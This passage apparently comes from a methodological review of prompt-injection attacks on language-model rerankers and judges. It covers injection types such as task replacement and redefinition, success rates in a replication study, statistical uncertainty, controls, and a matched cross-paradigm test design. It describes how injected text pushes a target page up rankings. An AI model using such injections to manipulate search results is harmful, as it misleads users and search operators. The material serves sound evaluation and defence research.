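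Leaving out an attack family still tests a detector only on attacks that already exist. An attacker who can query the detector could keep rewriting a passage until it passes. Newer attacks may also get past an older detector even if they weren't designed to evade it. On DARA, a grammar-based detector caught attacks somewhat reliably, with 73 percent accuracy, because PRADA and PAT often produce clumsy text. CRAFT's passages average 0.8 on that kind of test, the same as the originals, so the detector would have little basis for telling them apart.

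Queries can also leak from training to test data. DARA's test queries are half of the 6,980 in MS MARCO's development set. Khosrojerdi and colleagues drew their 1,000 queries at random from the same set, so about 500 of them are probably in DARA's test set too. Anyone who trains a defence on Gold and tests it on DARA should remove the shared queries first.

Equal numbers of clean and attacked passages cause a further problem, because real candidate lists are mostly clean. Chen and colleagues also ran the detectors on lists of up to 1,000 candidates with at most three attacked passages. They measured the ranking by MRR@10, which is higher when the first relevant passage appears nearer the top. The attacks lowered it from 0.392 to 0.360, and the RoBERTa detector that takes only the passage as input raised it to 0.384. A version that also uses the query was more accurate on the balanced test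 (99.4 percent against 98.0), but it lowered MRR@10 to 0.345, worse than using no detector. It removed relevant passages because it had partly learned to recognize relevance.

### What to publish

Chen and colleagues released DARA's text without scores or ranks because MiniLM's scores can vary with the hardware. They warn that some attacks, most likely PRADA's, whose gains in score can be tiny, may fail on another machine even with the same ranker. That is a good reason to publish the ranks, since other researchers could then check whether their setup reproduces them before attributing a difference in results to the ranker.

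A reusable release needs at least the following:

- **The clean and attacked passages**, with the query and an identifier for each passage. Failed attacks belong here too, since without them nobody can calculate a success rate.
- **The attack settings**: the code version, random seeds, any prompts for the model that wrote the text, and the number of attempts per passage. Without these, researchers can replay the attack but can't adapt it to a new ranker.
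- **The rule for choosing targets**, including which ranker supplied the list and which one chose the final text.
- **The ranker's input**, meaning its prompt and, for rankers that read several passages together, the order in which they appeared.
- **The clean outputs**, with ranks and scores for pointwise rankers and the raw text for language models.

Among the machine-made collections, the one by Khosrojerdi and colleagues comes closest to being reusable on other rankers. It provides the original and attacked text, the insertion point, the change in rank, fluency scores, the code and the prompts.

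In pairs and sets of four, the target may depend on which passage the ranker rejected in the clean run. A stored set with the attack only in passage D is no use for a ranker that had already chosen D. An instruction injection is the same text in any passage, so researchers can store four versions of each set, each with a different passage attacked. Every ranker can then have a target that it rejected, and researchers can also use the results for all four versions to compare rankers on identical targets.

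## How far do sampling, invalid outputs and missing controls move the figures?

In February 2026, Yin and colleagues reran Qian and colleagues' tests on pairs, sets and lists to check whether they would get about the same attack success rates. They used the released code and the same eight models.

The table compares the two studies on the TREC 2019 queries. It gives the average gap in success rate across the eight models and the largest gap for any one model, both in percentage points.

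| Format | Injection type | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Task replacement | 2.2 | 4.7 (Qwen3-14B) |
| Pairs | Redefinition | 2.4 | 18.8 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Sets | Task replacement | 5.9 | 19.1 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Sets | Redefinition | 3.4 | 22.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Lists | Task replacement | 10.1 | 24.3 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Lists | Redefinition | 3.8 | 10.6 (Qwen3-1.7B) |

Agreement is close on average for pairs and sets, but it varies between models. For pairs under redefinition, seven of the eight models came within 0.3 points of the original result. The eighth, Qwen3-8B, fell from 26.8 to 8.0 percent and accounts for nearly all of the average gap. In sets, the same model's rate under redefinition rose from 61.7 to 83.8 percent. Both gaps reappear on the 2020 queries, so they are unlikely to be due to an unlucky sample.

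Yin and colleagues suspect small differences in the computing environment as the cause. They ran most of the open models on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a program for serving language models, while the original team used version 0.8.5. They also had to choose their own serving settings, such as the number format, because the original paper doesn't give them. This explanation is possible, since rounding can change a close decision, but they didn't test it by running the two setups side by side.

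The ten-point gap for lists is easier to explain, because the two studies ran different attacks in that test. The original task-replacement text for lists contained an error that caused invalid outputs, and Yin and colleagues used a corrected text after consulting the original team. The corrected text still produced invalid outputs, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote fewer valid lists with it (2,919) than in the original study (3,482).

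Some of the other results agree more closely than independent random samples should. Gemma-3-27B flipped 2,908 of 4,096 pairs under redefinition in the original study and 2,906 in the replication, where a difference of a few dozen would be normal. The released code probably draws the same pairs every time. If so, the replication is good evidence that the results hold on different hardware and software, but it doesn't measure how much they would change with other queries.

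### What to divide by

A language model sometimes writes something that the test program can't read as a choice or a ranking. Yin and colleagues leave these outputs out of the success rate. With $S$ successes, $V$ valid outputs and $N$ instances, there are two possible rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{valid}}=\frac{S}{V},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{all}}=\frac{S}{N}$$

The choice matters most for task replacement in lists. These are three of the replication's results on the 2019 queries, each from 4,096 instances:

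| Model | Successes | Valid outputs | Share of valid outputs | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,225 | 4,014 | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,595 | 2,919 | 54.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,703 | 4,007 | 42.5% | 41.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B is about as vulnerable as Gemma-3-12B and clearly more vulnerable than Qwen3-14B by the first rate, but the least vulnerable of the three by the second.

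The more useful rate depends on what the search engine does with an unreadable list. If it keeps the previous order, the attack has failed, and 38.9 percent is the right figure for Llama. If it reruns the model until it gets a valid list, the rate should be closer to 54.6 percent, provided that the retries turn out like the lists that were valid the first time. The retries may differ, and if all 1,177 missing lists would have put the target first, the rate would be 67.7 percent.

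An attack can also cause invalid output. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 4,043 valid lists under redefinition, which shows that it can handle the format, so the task-replacement text must have caused most of the invalid outputs. The furniture shop gains nothing from an invalid list, but the search engine gets no usable reranking for that query. It therefore makes sense to count successes, failures and invalid outputs separately. The clean run needs its own count of invalid outputs because, when the target rule depends on the clean choice, an instance without a readable clean choice has no target.

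In a more extreme case from the original study, Qian and colleagues report that task replacement put the target first in 243 of 256 lists from Gemma-3-27B, or 94.9 percent. They don't explain what happened to the other 3,840 instances. If the model's output was invalid in all of them, the attack succeeded in only 5.9 percent of instances. The replication got 3,815 valid lists from the same model and a success rate of 92.8 percent. The original rate therefore seems to have been about right, but readers could not have known that from the 256 lists alone.

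The two Flan-T5 models produced no usable lists, even from clean passages, so their success rate of 0.00 percent in every listwise test is not evidence of robustness. With no valid outputs, the rate is zero divided by zero, and the table should have left those cells blank. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor match between the prompt and the models' training, and note that earlier researchers had to write special list prompts for these models.

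The evidence that the Flan-T5 models resist these attacks therefore comes only from pairs and sets, where no attack succeeded against them more than 7.3 percent of the time. The published averages aren't quite comparable, because those for Flan-T5 cover the eight tests on pairs and sets, while those for the other models also include four tests on lists. Over the same eight tests, the average for Qwen3-0.6B rises from 50.0 to 70.2 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the smaller Flan-T5. The average for Gemma-3-1B, which is also similar in size, drops from 8.3 to 7.3 percent. The smaller Flan-T5 therefore looks more than twenty times as robust as Qwen3-0.6B but only about twice as robust as Gemma-3-1B, although Gemma-3-1B could hardly rank passages at all.

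### Ninety-five instances from one query

For a rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is probably wider than the 1.5 points or so either way (at the 95 percent level) that 4,096 independent instances would give. The 2019 instances come from at most 43 judged queries, an average of at least 95 or so per query. Instances from the same query share a topic and often some of the same passages, so their results tend to agree. Each pair also appears in both orders, so the 4,096 instances contain only about 2,048 different pairs.

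Statisticians call such groups clusters. The loss of precision depends on the cluster size $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between results in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for the *design effect*, as used to plan trials that assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment:

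$$\text{DE}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\text{DE}}$$

The effective sample size, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent instances that would give the same precision. With 4,096 instances from 43 queries and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1+94.3\times 0.1=10.4$, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 390.

| Correlation within a query | Effective sample size | Margin of error at a rate of 50% |
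|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.01 | 2,109 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.05 | 717 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.1 | 393 | ±4.9 points |
| 0.2 | 206 | ±6.8 points |
| 1 | 43 | ±14.9 points |

Neither study reports the correlation or how many instances came from each query. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0.00 and 0.20, but search queries may differ a lot from groups of students in this respect.

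Tests of language models are a closer comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares naive standard errors with ones that allow for clusters on three such tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Under the design-effect formula, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Assuming 0.1 for attack tests is therefore fairly cautious.

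Comparing the two TREC years gives a rough check, since they use different queries. In the replication, redefinition flipped 71.0 percent of Gemma-3-27B's pairs for 2019 and 65.0 percent for 2020. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates were 91.6 and 84.7 percent. If all instances were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.0 points for the 27B model or 1.4 points for the 12B model. The attack probably works better on some queries than on others, though the two years may also differ in how assessors chose and graded passages. Yin and colleagues emphasize that the rates for the two years have a correlation of 0.995. Tests with high rates in one year therefore also have high rates in the other, but the rates can still shift by several points.

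Adding instances per query barely helps. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 4,096 to 16,384 instances raises the effective sample size from 393 to only 420. Spreading the original 4,096 instances over the 97 queries from both years would raise it to about 800 without extra model calls.

Researchers can measure the uncertainty without assuming a correlation by resampling whole queries, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

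1. Draw 43 queries at random from the 43, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every instance of each drawn query, once for each time it was drawn.
3. Calculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.

These are the steps in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, which applies them to repeated diagnostic tests on the same pigs. The method underestimates the variation, but according to *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, the bias is small unless there are very few clusters.

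Suppose an attack succeeds in every instance for 22 queries and in none for the other 21, for a success rate of 51 percent. Treating the instances as independent gives an interval of about 50 to 53 percent, while resampling queries gives about 36 to 66 percent. The wider interval is the appropriate one because the attack was tested on only 43 queries and worked on about half of them.

Comparisons between rankers can be more precise than this suggests. If both rankers face the same queries, researchers can calculate the difference in success rate for each query and then resample those differences. Miller recommends pairing because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. For two rankers with rates near 50 percent and effective samples of 393, the margin on the difference is about 7 points if researchers treat the results as unrelated. It shrinks to about 5 points if the results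 have a correlation of 0.5.

Clustering makes little practical difference to the strongest results. Llama-3.3-70B flipped all 4,096 pairs under task replacement. Even if each of the 43 queries counted only once, 43 successes out of 43 would put the true rate above 93 percent with 95 percent confidence.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

A ranker may switch to the target passage because its answers vary between runs, or because any added text would have changed its choice. An attack test counts these switches as effects of the injected text too.

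Sampling is a common problem with language models, which often choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for statistics on model tests, two sampled runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models. In an attack test, researchers can measure this variation by running the clean instance again and counting how often the ranker switches to the passage that would have carried the attack.

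The expected rate is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose the ranker chooses among $n$ passages, picks passage $i$ with probability $p_i$, and makes each choice independently of the last. Suppose also that the target is a random one of the passages it didn't pick the first time. The chance that it picks the target on the second run is then

$$\text{Floor}=\frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{n-1}$$

| Ranker | Two passages | Four passages |
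|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Picks its favourite 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly | 18% | 6% |
| Always gives the same answer | 0% | 0% |

Without a rerun, low and middling success rates are hard to interpret. In the replication, task replacement put the target first in 22.1 percent of Qwen3-8B's lists. If the model chose the first passage almost at random (25 percent), the attack would have achieved nothing. The added text would have caused all of those successes if the model always gave the same answer to the same input. Rates near 100 percent don't have this problem because they are far above 25 percent.

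A deterministic ranker always gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning it always gives a floor of zero switches. But the attacked input differs from the clean one, and any change of that size might have made the ranker switch. The right comparison is harmless text of the same length in the same place, like the control words Parry and colleagues used on pointwise rankers.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs. The ranker switches to the target in 30 pairs when nothing is changed, in 110 when harmless text is added to the target, and in 600 when the injection is added. The success rate is 60 percent, but only 49 percentage points of that depend on the content of the injected text.

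If the harmless text is an ordinary sentence on another topic, it can match the injection's length but doesn't look like an instruction. A second control could keep the injection's layout but ask for something that doesn't favour any passage. If this also moved the target to first place, the unusual formatting would explain part of the attack's success.

Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues report a rerun or a harmless-text control. Adding both need not require more runs. The published design runs each of 4,096 instances twice, for 8,192 runs. Running 1,024 instances four times (clean, clean again, with harmless text and with the attack) takes half as many, 4,096. With a correlation of 0.1 within queries, the effective sample size falls only from 393 to 312. The short example scripts that ielab provides with the replication's code already use 1,024 instances.

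### Longer texts and fewer grades

Yin and colleagues also tested four collections from BEIR, a group of search datasets on different subjects. Every model's average success rate on these collections was slightly lower than its rate on the TREC queries, and the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.97. Success rates varied much more between models than between collections.

The collections still differed somewhat. Attack success rates were high on DBpedia, unexpectedly low on SciFact, and lower on Touché-2020 than on TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection. The table combines figures from *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) with the number of grade values in the replication's code.

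| Collection | Average words per text | Grade values in the code | Test queries | Relevant texts per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 49.7 | 3 | 400 | 38.2 |
| TREC-COVID | 160.8 | 4 | 50 | 493.5 |
| SciFact | 213.6 | 2 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Touché-2020 | 292.4 | 6 | 49 | 19.0 |

Yin and colleagues suggest that long texts dilute the injection. A 50-word injection would make up half of an average DBpedia text but only 15 percent of an average one from Touché-2020. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't vary length on its own. They treat TREC-COVID and Touché-2020 as having the same kind of grades, but the code lists four values for one and six for the other. The two collections also differ in subject and in how many relevant texts each query has. A direct test would shorten or pad the same passages to several lengths and keep the queries, grades and injection fixed.

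Their explanation for SciFact is weaker. They say its two-grade scale makes the passages in a set more alike in relevance, but a ranker's choice should be easier to change between similar passages than between a good one and a bad one, so the effect would more likely go the other way.

SciFact's sparse labels may be another cause. ir-datasets' *beir/scifact/test* lists 339 judgments for 300 queries, and at 1.1 relevant texts per query, nearly all of those judgments must be positive. If every query has at least one judgment, no more than 13 queries can have four. The sets of four must come from those few queries or include texts that nobody judged. If the unjudged texts came from anywhere in the collection, a typical set would contain one clear answer and three unrelated texts, and an attack would have to beat the clear answer. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by merging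 the four TREC grades into two and building new sets from the same passages.

### The start or the end of the passage

The injection's position in the passage affects success rates, but not consistently. For pairs, moving the injection usually made little difference. For sets, Yin and colleagues found that placing it at the end of the passage typically raised the success rate by about 20 points for redefinition with Qwen3 models, and by 10 to 20 points for task replacement with Gemma-3 models. For lists, the original study found that success rates for redefinition differed by less than four points between start and end for each of the four models it tested.

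The exceptions are large enough to matter. These rates are from the replication on the 2019 queries:

| Model | Format | Injection type | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Sets | Redefinition | 47.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Sets | Task replacement | 82.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Sets | Redefinition | 31.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pairs | Redefinition | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sets | Redefinition | 95.6% | 83.9% |

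Qwen3-30B-A3B was more vulnerable to injections at the start in all six combinations of format and injection type. Yin and colleagues propose that most language models give extra weight to the text that comes last, and that placement matters less in pairs because the injection competes with less other text. The first idea doesn't fit Qwen3-30B-A3B, and neither explains why Gemma-3-4B was more vulnerable to injections at the start in pairs and at the end in sets.

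The target passage's position in the input may be part of the explanation, since an injection in the last passage is closest to the request for an answer. Shuffling the passages balances the positions on average but also hides differences between positions. The researchers already know each target's position in the input, so they could report success rates for every combination of passage position and injection placement without running the models again.

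## Which paradigm is easiest to attack, and can figures be compared across them?

According to Yin and colleagues, redefinition flipped 3 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's pairs, won 71 percent of its sets of four and took first place in 18 percent of its lists of four. These figures don't establish that the model is safest when it compares passages in pairs, because they count different events and because a search engine still has to turn the model's choices into a ranking, which works differently in each paradigm.

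### What the attacked passage can change

The table compares the four paradigms for a search engine that selects the best 10 of 100 passages. The target is the furniture page D.

| | Pointwise | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an edit to D can affect | D's own score | The choice in each pair with D | The choice in each set with D | The whole order of each list with D |
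| Usual success event | D rises at all | The model switches to D | The model picks D out of four | D comes first of four |
| Model calls | 100 | 9,900 for all pairs in both orders, or up to about 600 with heapsort | About 125 with heapsort | 9 with lists of 20 |
| Effect of input order | None | Two calls average it out | A set of four has 24 orders | Too many orders to test |
| Main practical limit | Usually needs the model's probabilities | Cost | Many calls in sequence | The model must write a valid list |

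The listwise figure assumes lists of 20 that move up ten places after each call, as with RankZephyr. Models with a small input limit need far more calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* explains that the Flan-T5 models in the original setwise study received lists of four because they read at most 512 tokens. If the list moves up two places at a time, one pass takes 49 calls and can carry only two passages from the bottom to the top. Finding the top ten therefore takes five passes, or 245 calls.

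Calls also differ in how much computation they take. A call with 20 passages takes more than a call with two, but *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025), a comparison of sorting algorithms for pairwise ranking, counts every call as one unit regardless of length.

An attack's success also depends on how the system combines its calls. With lists of 20, D can move from 100th place into the top ten by finishing in the top half of nine lists in a row. It never has to come first, so a test that counts only first place in lists of four would miss an attack that works this way.

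*Beyond Reproducibility* proposes a variant of setwise ranking that keeps a sorted top ten and compares the passage in tenth place with a few outside candidates at a time. It makes 23 percent fewer calls than heapsort. But a candidate that wins one of these comparisons enters the top ten at once, while heapsort may require it to win several times. An attack with the same success rate on small sets could therefore do more harm under this variant.

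Changing the order of the input can be an attack on a listwise ranker. *Ranked by Position* (2026) reordered the candidates given to eight rerankers in three recommendation domains. With an attack budget of 50, its measure of items pushed into the top five reached 0.57. The furniture shop can't choose the order directly, but editing D can change D's BM25 rank and so its place in the input. Rerankers whose output changed more under ordinary shuffling were also more vulnerable, so researchers can screen for this weakness without running an attack.

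Operators have no strong reason to prefer one of the three comparative paradigms for its ranking quality. Across eight search collections in *RankSteer* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had an average nDCG@10 of 0.483 with listwise ranking, 0.470 with pairwise and 0.461 with setwise. The paper's own method, which adjusts a pointwise ranker's internal representations, came close to listwise quality. *Can It Reach the Generator?* ruled out pairwise ranking because of its cost and chose listwise over setwise because listwise scored higher in preliminary tests, though by less than 0.01 on every measure.

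### Is setwise ranking the most susceptible?

Yin and colleagues measured damage to full rankings only with setwise heapsort. They say they chose it to save computation and because, in their tests on small sets, setwise ranking was the paradigm "most susceptible to manipulation". The table shows their success rates on the 2019 queries, averaged over the eight models in the replication.

| Injection type | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
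|---|---|---|---|
| Task replacement | 96.8% | 90.7% | 49.1% |
| Redefinition | 70.9% | 90.8% | 80.2% |
| Average of both | 83.9% | 90.8% | 64.7% |

Setwise ranking has the highest overall average because both injections work well on it. But it is rarely the most vulnerable paradigm for a particular model and injection. Of the 16 combinations, pairwise ranking has the highest rate in ten, listwise in four and setwise in only two. Task replacement worked best on pairs for all eight models. Under redefinition, the order changes from model to model:

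| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The setwise lead under redefinition comes entirely from the two smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Without them, the averages are 97.6 percent for listwise ranking, 95.4 for setwise and 92.7 for pairwise. The very low pairwise rates of those two models may reflect a fixed preference for one position rather than resistance to the attack.

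The listwise average for task replacement also deserves little weight. Yin and colleagues had corrected the injected text for lists, so it no longer matched the text in pairs and sets, and they therefore left this test out of their later comparisons. Only redefinition allows a fair comparison of all three paradigms, and even there the success rate expected by chance is higher for pairs.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that setwise ranking was the most consistently vulnerable of the three paradigms for these eight models. No setwise rate fell below 70 percent, while pairwise rates fell as low as 3 percent and listwise rates as low as 18 percent. This pattern doesn't hold for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where redefinition flipped 75 percent of pairs but won only 37 percent of sets.

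Yin and colleagues left pointwise ranking out of the comparison because they reasoned that these attacks target a model's preferences between passages. That is a good reason not to test task replacement on pointwise rankers, since the attack has to refer to the answer the ranker is supposed to give. Qian and colleagues accordingly class task replacement as an attack that requires some knowledge of the system. But they describe redefinition as independent of the ranking paradigm, so a researcher could try it on a pointwise language model with little or no change. Until someone does, a paradigm can only be called the most susceptible of the three compared.

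### Evidence from models that judge answers

Researchers also use language models to judge summaries and chatbot answers. A judge can score each text alone (absolute scoring), much like a pointwise ranker, or choose between two, much like a pairwise ranker. Studies disagree about which mode is harder to attack. Their evidence comes from a different task than passage ranking, since these judges mostly assess the quality of writing or how well an answer follows instructions.

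Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found absolute scoring much easier to attack than comparison. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, they searched for short phrases that raise any text's rating when added to its end, with a separate search for each mode. One of their datasets has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. They attacked one summary at a time and averaged the attacked summaries' ranks among the 16, which gives 8.50 without an attack. With Flan-T5-XL as the judge, a four-word phrase moved the average to 1.03 under absolute scoring, so nearly every summary ranked first when attacked. Under comparison, the average only moved to 7.96.

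They suspected that comparison is safer because the judge sees each pair in both orders, so the phrase has to work in both positions. To test this, they repeated the search twice, once with the attacked summary always first and once with it always second. The best average ranks were 6.17 and 7.06, respectively, compared with 6.97 for the best phrase in the ordinary test. Most of the difference between the modes therefore remains unexplained.

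The phrases for absolute scoring didn't always work on other judges. The same four words moved the average rank to 2.30 with Llama-2-7B but to 9.48 with GPT-3.5 and 10.46 with Mistral-7B, both worse than no attack.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It measured how often judges agreed with people on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and on 1,131 ordinary pairs.

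| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scored separately | Adversarial pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Judges that compared two answers directly were more accurate on ordinary pairs than judges that assessed each answer separately, but less accurate on adversarial pairs. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that came with an explanation, the explanation correctly described the weakness of the answer that won. When GPT-4o-mini assessed each answer separately before comparing them, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 68.0 to 78.1 percent. The gap between the two modes shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o, so it may be small or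 absent in current models.

A later study, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), is closer to an attack test because it tested both modes on the same answers before and after an edit. Another model rewrote the answer that a judge had rejected, making it sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Across four open models, the rewrite reversed about 35 percent of preferences under comparison and 9 percent under absolute scoring. The three styles gave almost the same results.

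Both sets of findings can be true because the attacks and measures differ. In the summary test, the 16 systems had average scores between 3.61 and 3.79 on a five-point scale without the attack. Adding the four-word phrase raised the average score by about one point, enough to pass nearly every competitor. When the model compared summaries instead, the phrase raised the average chance of winning only from 50 to 51.3 percent. The phrase exploits how a model scores a single text, which seems to matter less when the model also sees a normal summary.

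A change of style, by contrast, can reverse a direct comparison even when it is too small to reorder separate scores. If a judge scores two answers 5.6 and 5.2, and a more assertive tone adds 0.2 to the weaker one, the order stays the same. In a direct comparison, the tone may be the most noticeable difference between the answers, and the verdict reverses if the judge's preference for the weaker answer rises from 45 to 55 percent.

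Forced choices can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which wasn't statistically significant, yet it still picked winners in pairwise mode. Its choices often flipped when repeated if the scores were nearly equal. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of equal quality, the judges tied them in 85 to 93 percent of cases under absolute scoring but in only 2 to 7 percent under comparison.

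That last result may not hold for pointwise rankers. Ties this frequent suggest that the scores were whole numbers or rounded, which hides small changes. A ranker like monoT5 sorts by unrounded probabilities, so a tiny change can reorder two passages with similar scores.

Comparing passages doesn't protect rankers in general either, since task replacement flipped about 97 percent of pairs in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Flan-T5-XL resisted instruction injection in pairs and sets, but a four-word attack succeeded when it acted as an absolute judge. Its resistance may therefore depend on the attack or the paradigm, which gives reason to doubt that its architecture protects it in general.

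Pointwise and pairwise figures aren't always comparable, even within one study. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, attacked judges with edits to style and measured the gain in score. Their pointwise scale runs from 1 to 9, while their pairwise verdicts count as −1 or +1 on one benchmark and run from −2 to +2 on another. A one-point gain is therefore an eighth of the pointwise range, but half or a quarter of the pairwise range, depending on the benchmark.

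### A matched design

A fairer comparison of ranking paradigms would use one language model throughout and change only how it ranks:

1. Take the 97 judged TREC queries from 2019 and 2020, with BM25's top 100 passages for each in the same starting order.
2. For each query, draw a target at random from the passages that assessors graded 0, without using any model's output.
3. Write each alteration once and use the same text in all four paradigms. One version adds a sentence that is on topic but doesn't answer the query, another adds a redefinition, and a third adds harmless text as a control.
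4. Produce a full ranking under each paradigm for the clean passages and for each alteration.
5. Leave out targets that any of the four clean runs already places in the top ten. For the rest, count a success if the target enters the top ten.
6. Subtract the success rate of the harmless text, and compare the paradigms query by query.

This takes four runs per query. For all 97 queries, listwise ranking needs about 3,500 calls and setwise heapsort about 48,500. Pointwise ranking needs about 10,000, because only the target's score changes after the clean run. Pairwise ranking needs about a million if every pair is compared in both orders, nearly all in the clean runs. Most researchers would have to use heapsort instead or start with fewer candidates.

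The example query shows why success should depend on the final ranking. Suppose there are only four passages, every paradigm ranks them A, B, C, D before the attack, and readers see the top two. The shop adds the same sentence to D under each paradigm.

- **Pointwise:** D's score rises from 0.03 to 0.55, which puts it above C (0.40) but below B (0.71).
- **Pairwise:** D loses to A and beats C in both orders. Against B, it wins in one order and loses in the other, so each gets half a win. A has three wins, B and D have 1.5 each, and C has none. The system breaks the tie in favour of B, which BM25 had ranked higher.
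- **Setwise:** The model picks A from the four passages, then D from the remaining three, then B.
- **Listwise:** The model writes A, D, B, C.

| Paradigm | Result by the usual measure | Final order | Is D in the top two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Success, because D rose | A, B, D, C | No |
| Pairwise | D wins three of its six comparisons | A, B, D, C | No |
| Setwise | Failure, because the model picked A out of four | A, D, B, C | Yes |
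| Listwise | Failure, because D didn't come first | A, D, B, C | Yes |

By the usual measures, pointwise ranking looks the most vulnerable, and setwise and listwise ranking look safe. The final rankings give the opposite result.

An edit to D can also change the order of other passages without moving D. When Tripathi and colleagues tested judges, replacing one of three answers reversed the preference between the other two in 7 to 17 percent of cases. The same could happen when the shop edits D in a set or list. Researchers should therefore also record nDCG@10, because D's rank alone wouldn't show the change.

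### What the design can't equalise

Each paradigm needs its own prompt, and a badly worded prompt can make a paradigm look vulnerable. In their web test, Qian and colleagues used various ranking prompts to reflect the diversity of real systems. Researchers comparing paradigms could likewise use several prompts for each one and check whether results vary more between paradigms than between prompts.

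Using the same injected text for every paradigm isn't entirely fair either. A redefinition may suit a model that compares passages better than one that scores them alone, and the output requested in task replacement has to be a letter, a list or a relevance verdict, depending on the paradigm. Researchers could add a second test in which the attacker gets the same number of attempts to adapt the text to each paradigm. This would show how well each paradigm resists an attacker who knows which one is in use, while the first test would show how the effect of one fixed text varies across paradigms.

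The target's starting rank will differ between paradigms because their clean rankings differ. *Can It Reach the Generator?* avoids this by taking targets from fixed positions in the clean ranking, but notes that each further paradigm would then need a new baseline and new attack documents. The matched design uses the same documents for every paradigm and accepts different starting ranks, so its results should be reported by starting rank.

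Some differences are part of the paradigm and shouldn't be removed. If a passage has 56 words, the MS MARCO average, a 50-word injection makes up almost half the passage text in a pointwise model's input, but about 4 percent of the text in a list of 20 such passages. Padding the pointwise input to match would test a system that nobody uses. Requiring one language model for all four paradigms also rules out small trained rankers like monoT5, so the pointwise result wouldn't apply to them.

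### Which construction suits which purpose

Small frozen evaluation sets are enough to find out whether a model has a weakness. The target can be any passage the model rejected, and the attacker can try as many texts as the budget allows, because a success that beats the controls is evidence of a fault. Pairwise ranking is a good first test for task replacement, which worked best there. Redefinition is worth testing in all three comparative paradigms, because a model that resists it in pairwise ranking may fail in setwise ranking.

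Comparing rankers requires the matched design or something close to it. The targets must come from a source that favours neither ranker, and success must mean the same thing for both. Small sets can still work for rankers that use the same paradigm if both receive the same passages in the same order and the researcher reports results by the target's grade. Only the final rankings are comparable between paradigms.

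To estimate harm, researchers should test the search engine as it runs in practice, with the same first stage, sorting method and number of candidates. They need to test other paradigms only if the operator is considering a switch. They can attack one page at a time to estimate how much a single site, such as a furniture shop, could gain, and attack a growing share of the candidates to estimate how much worse the results could get for readers.

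Testing a defence requires attacks that it wasn't trained on, and enough attempts to break it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran such a test on pointwise rerankers that they had trained on altered text. They checked whether training against one kind of attack also helped against others, and whether the rerankers still ranked ordinary passages well. Their word-changing attacks start from an irrelevant passage and succeed when it ranks first. At each step, the attack keeps the 16 best versions and tries 16 changes to each, for up to 512 steps, so the reranker may score more than 130,000 versions of one passage. They found that a reranker can look more robust than it is when the attack tries fewer versions. They also recorded how many steps each attack needed, which can separate a good defence from a poor one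 even when every attack eventually succeeds.
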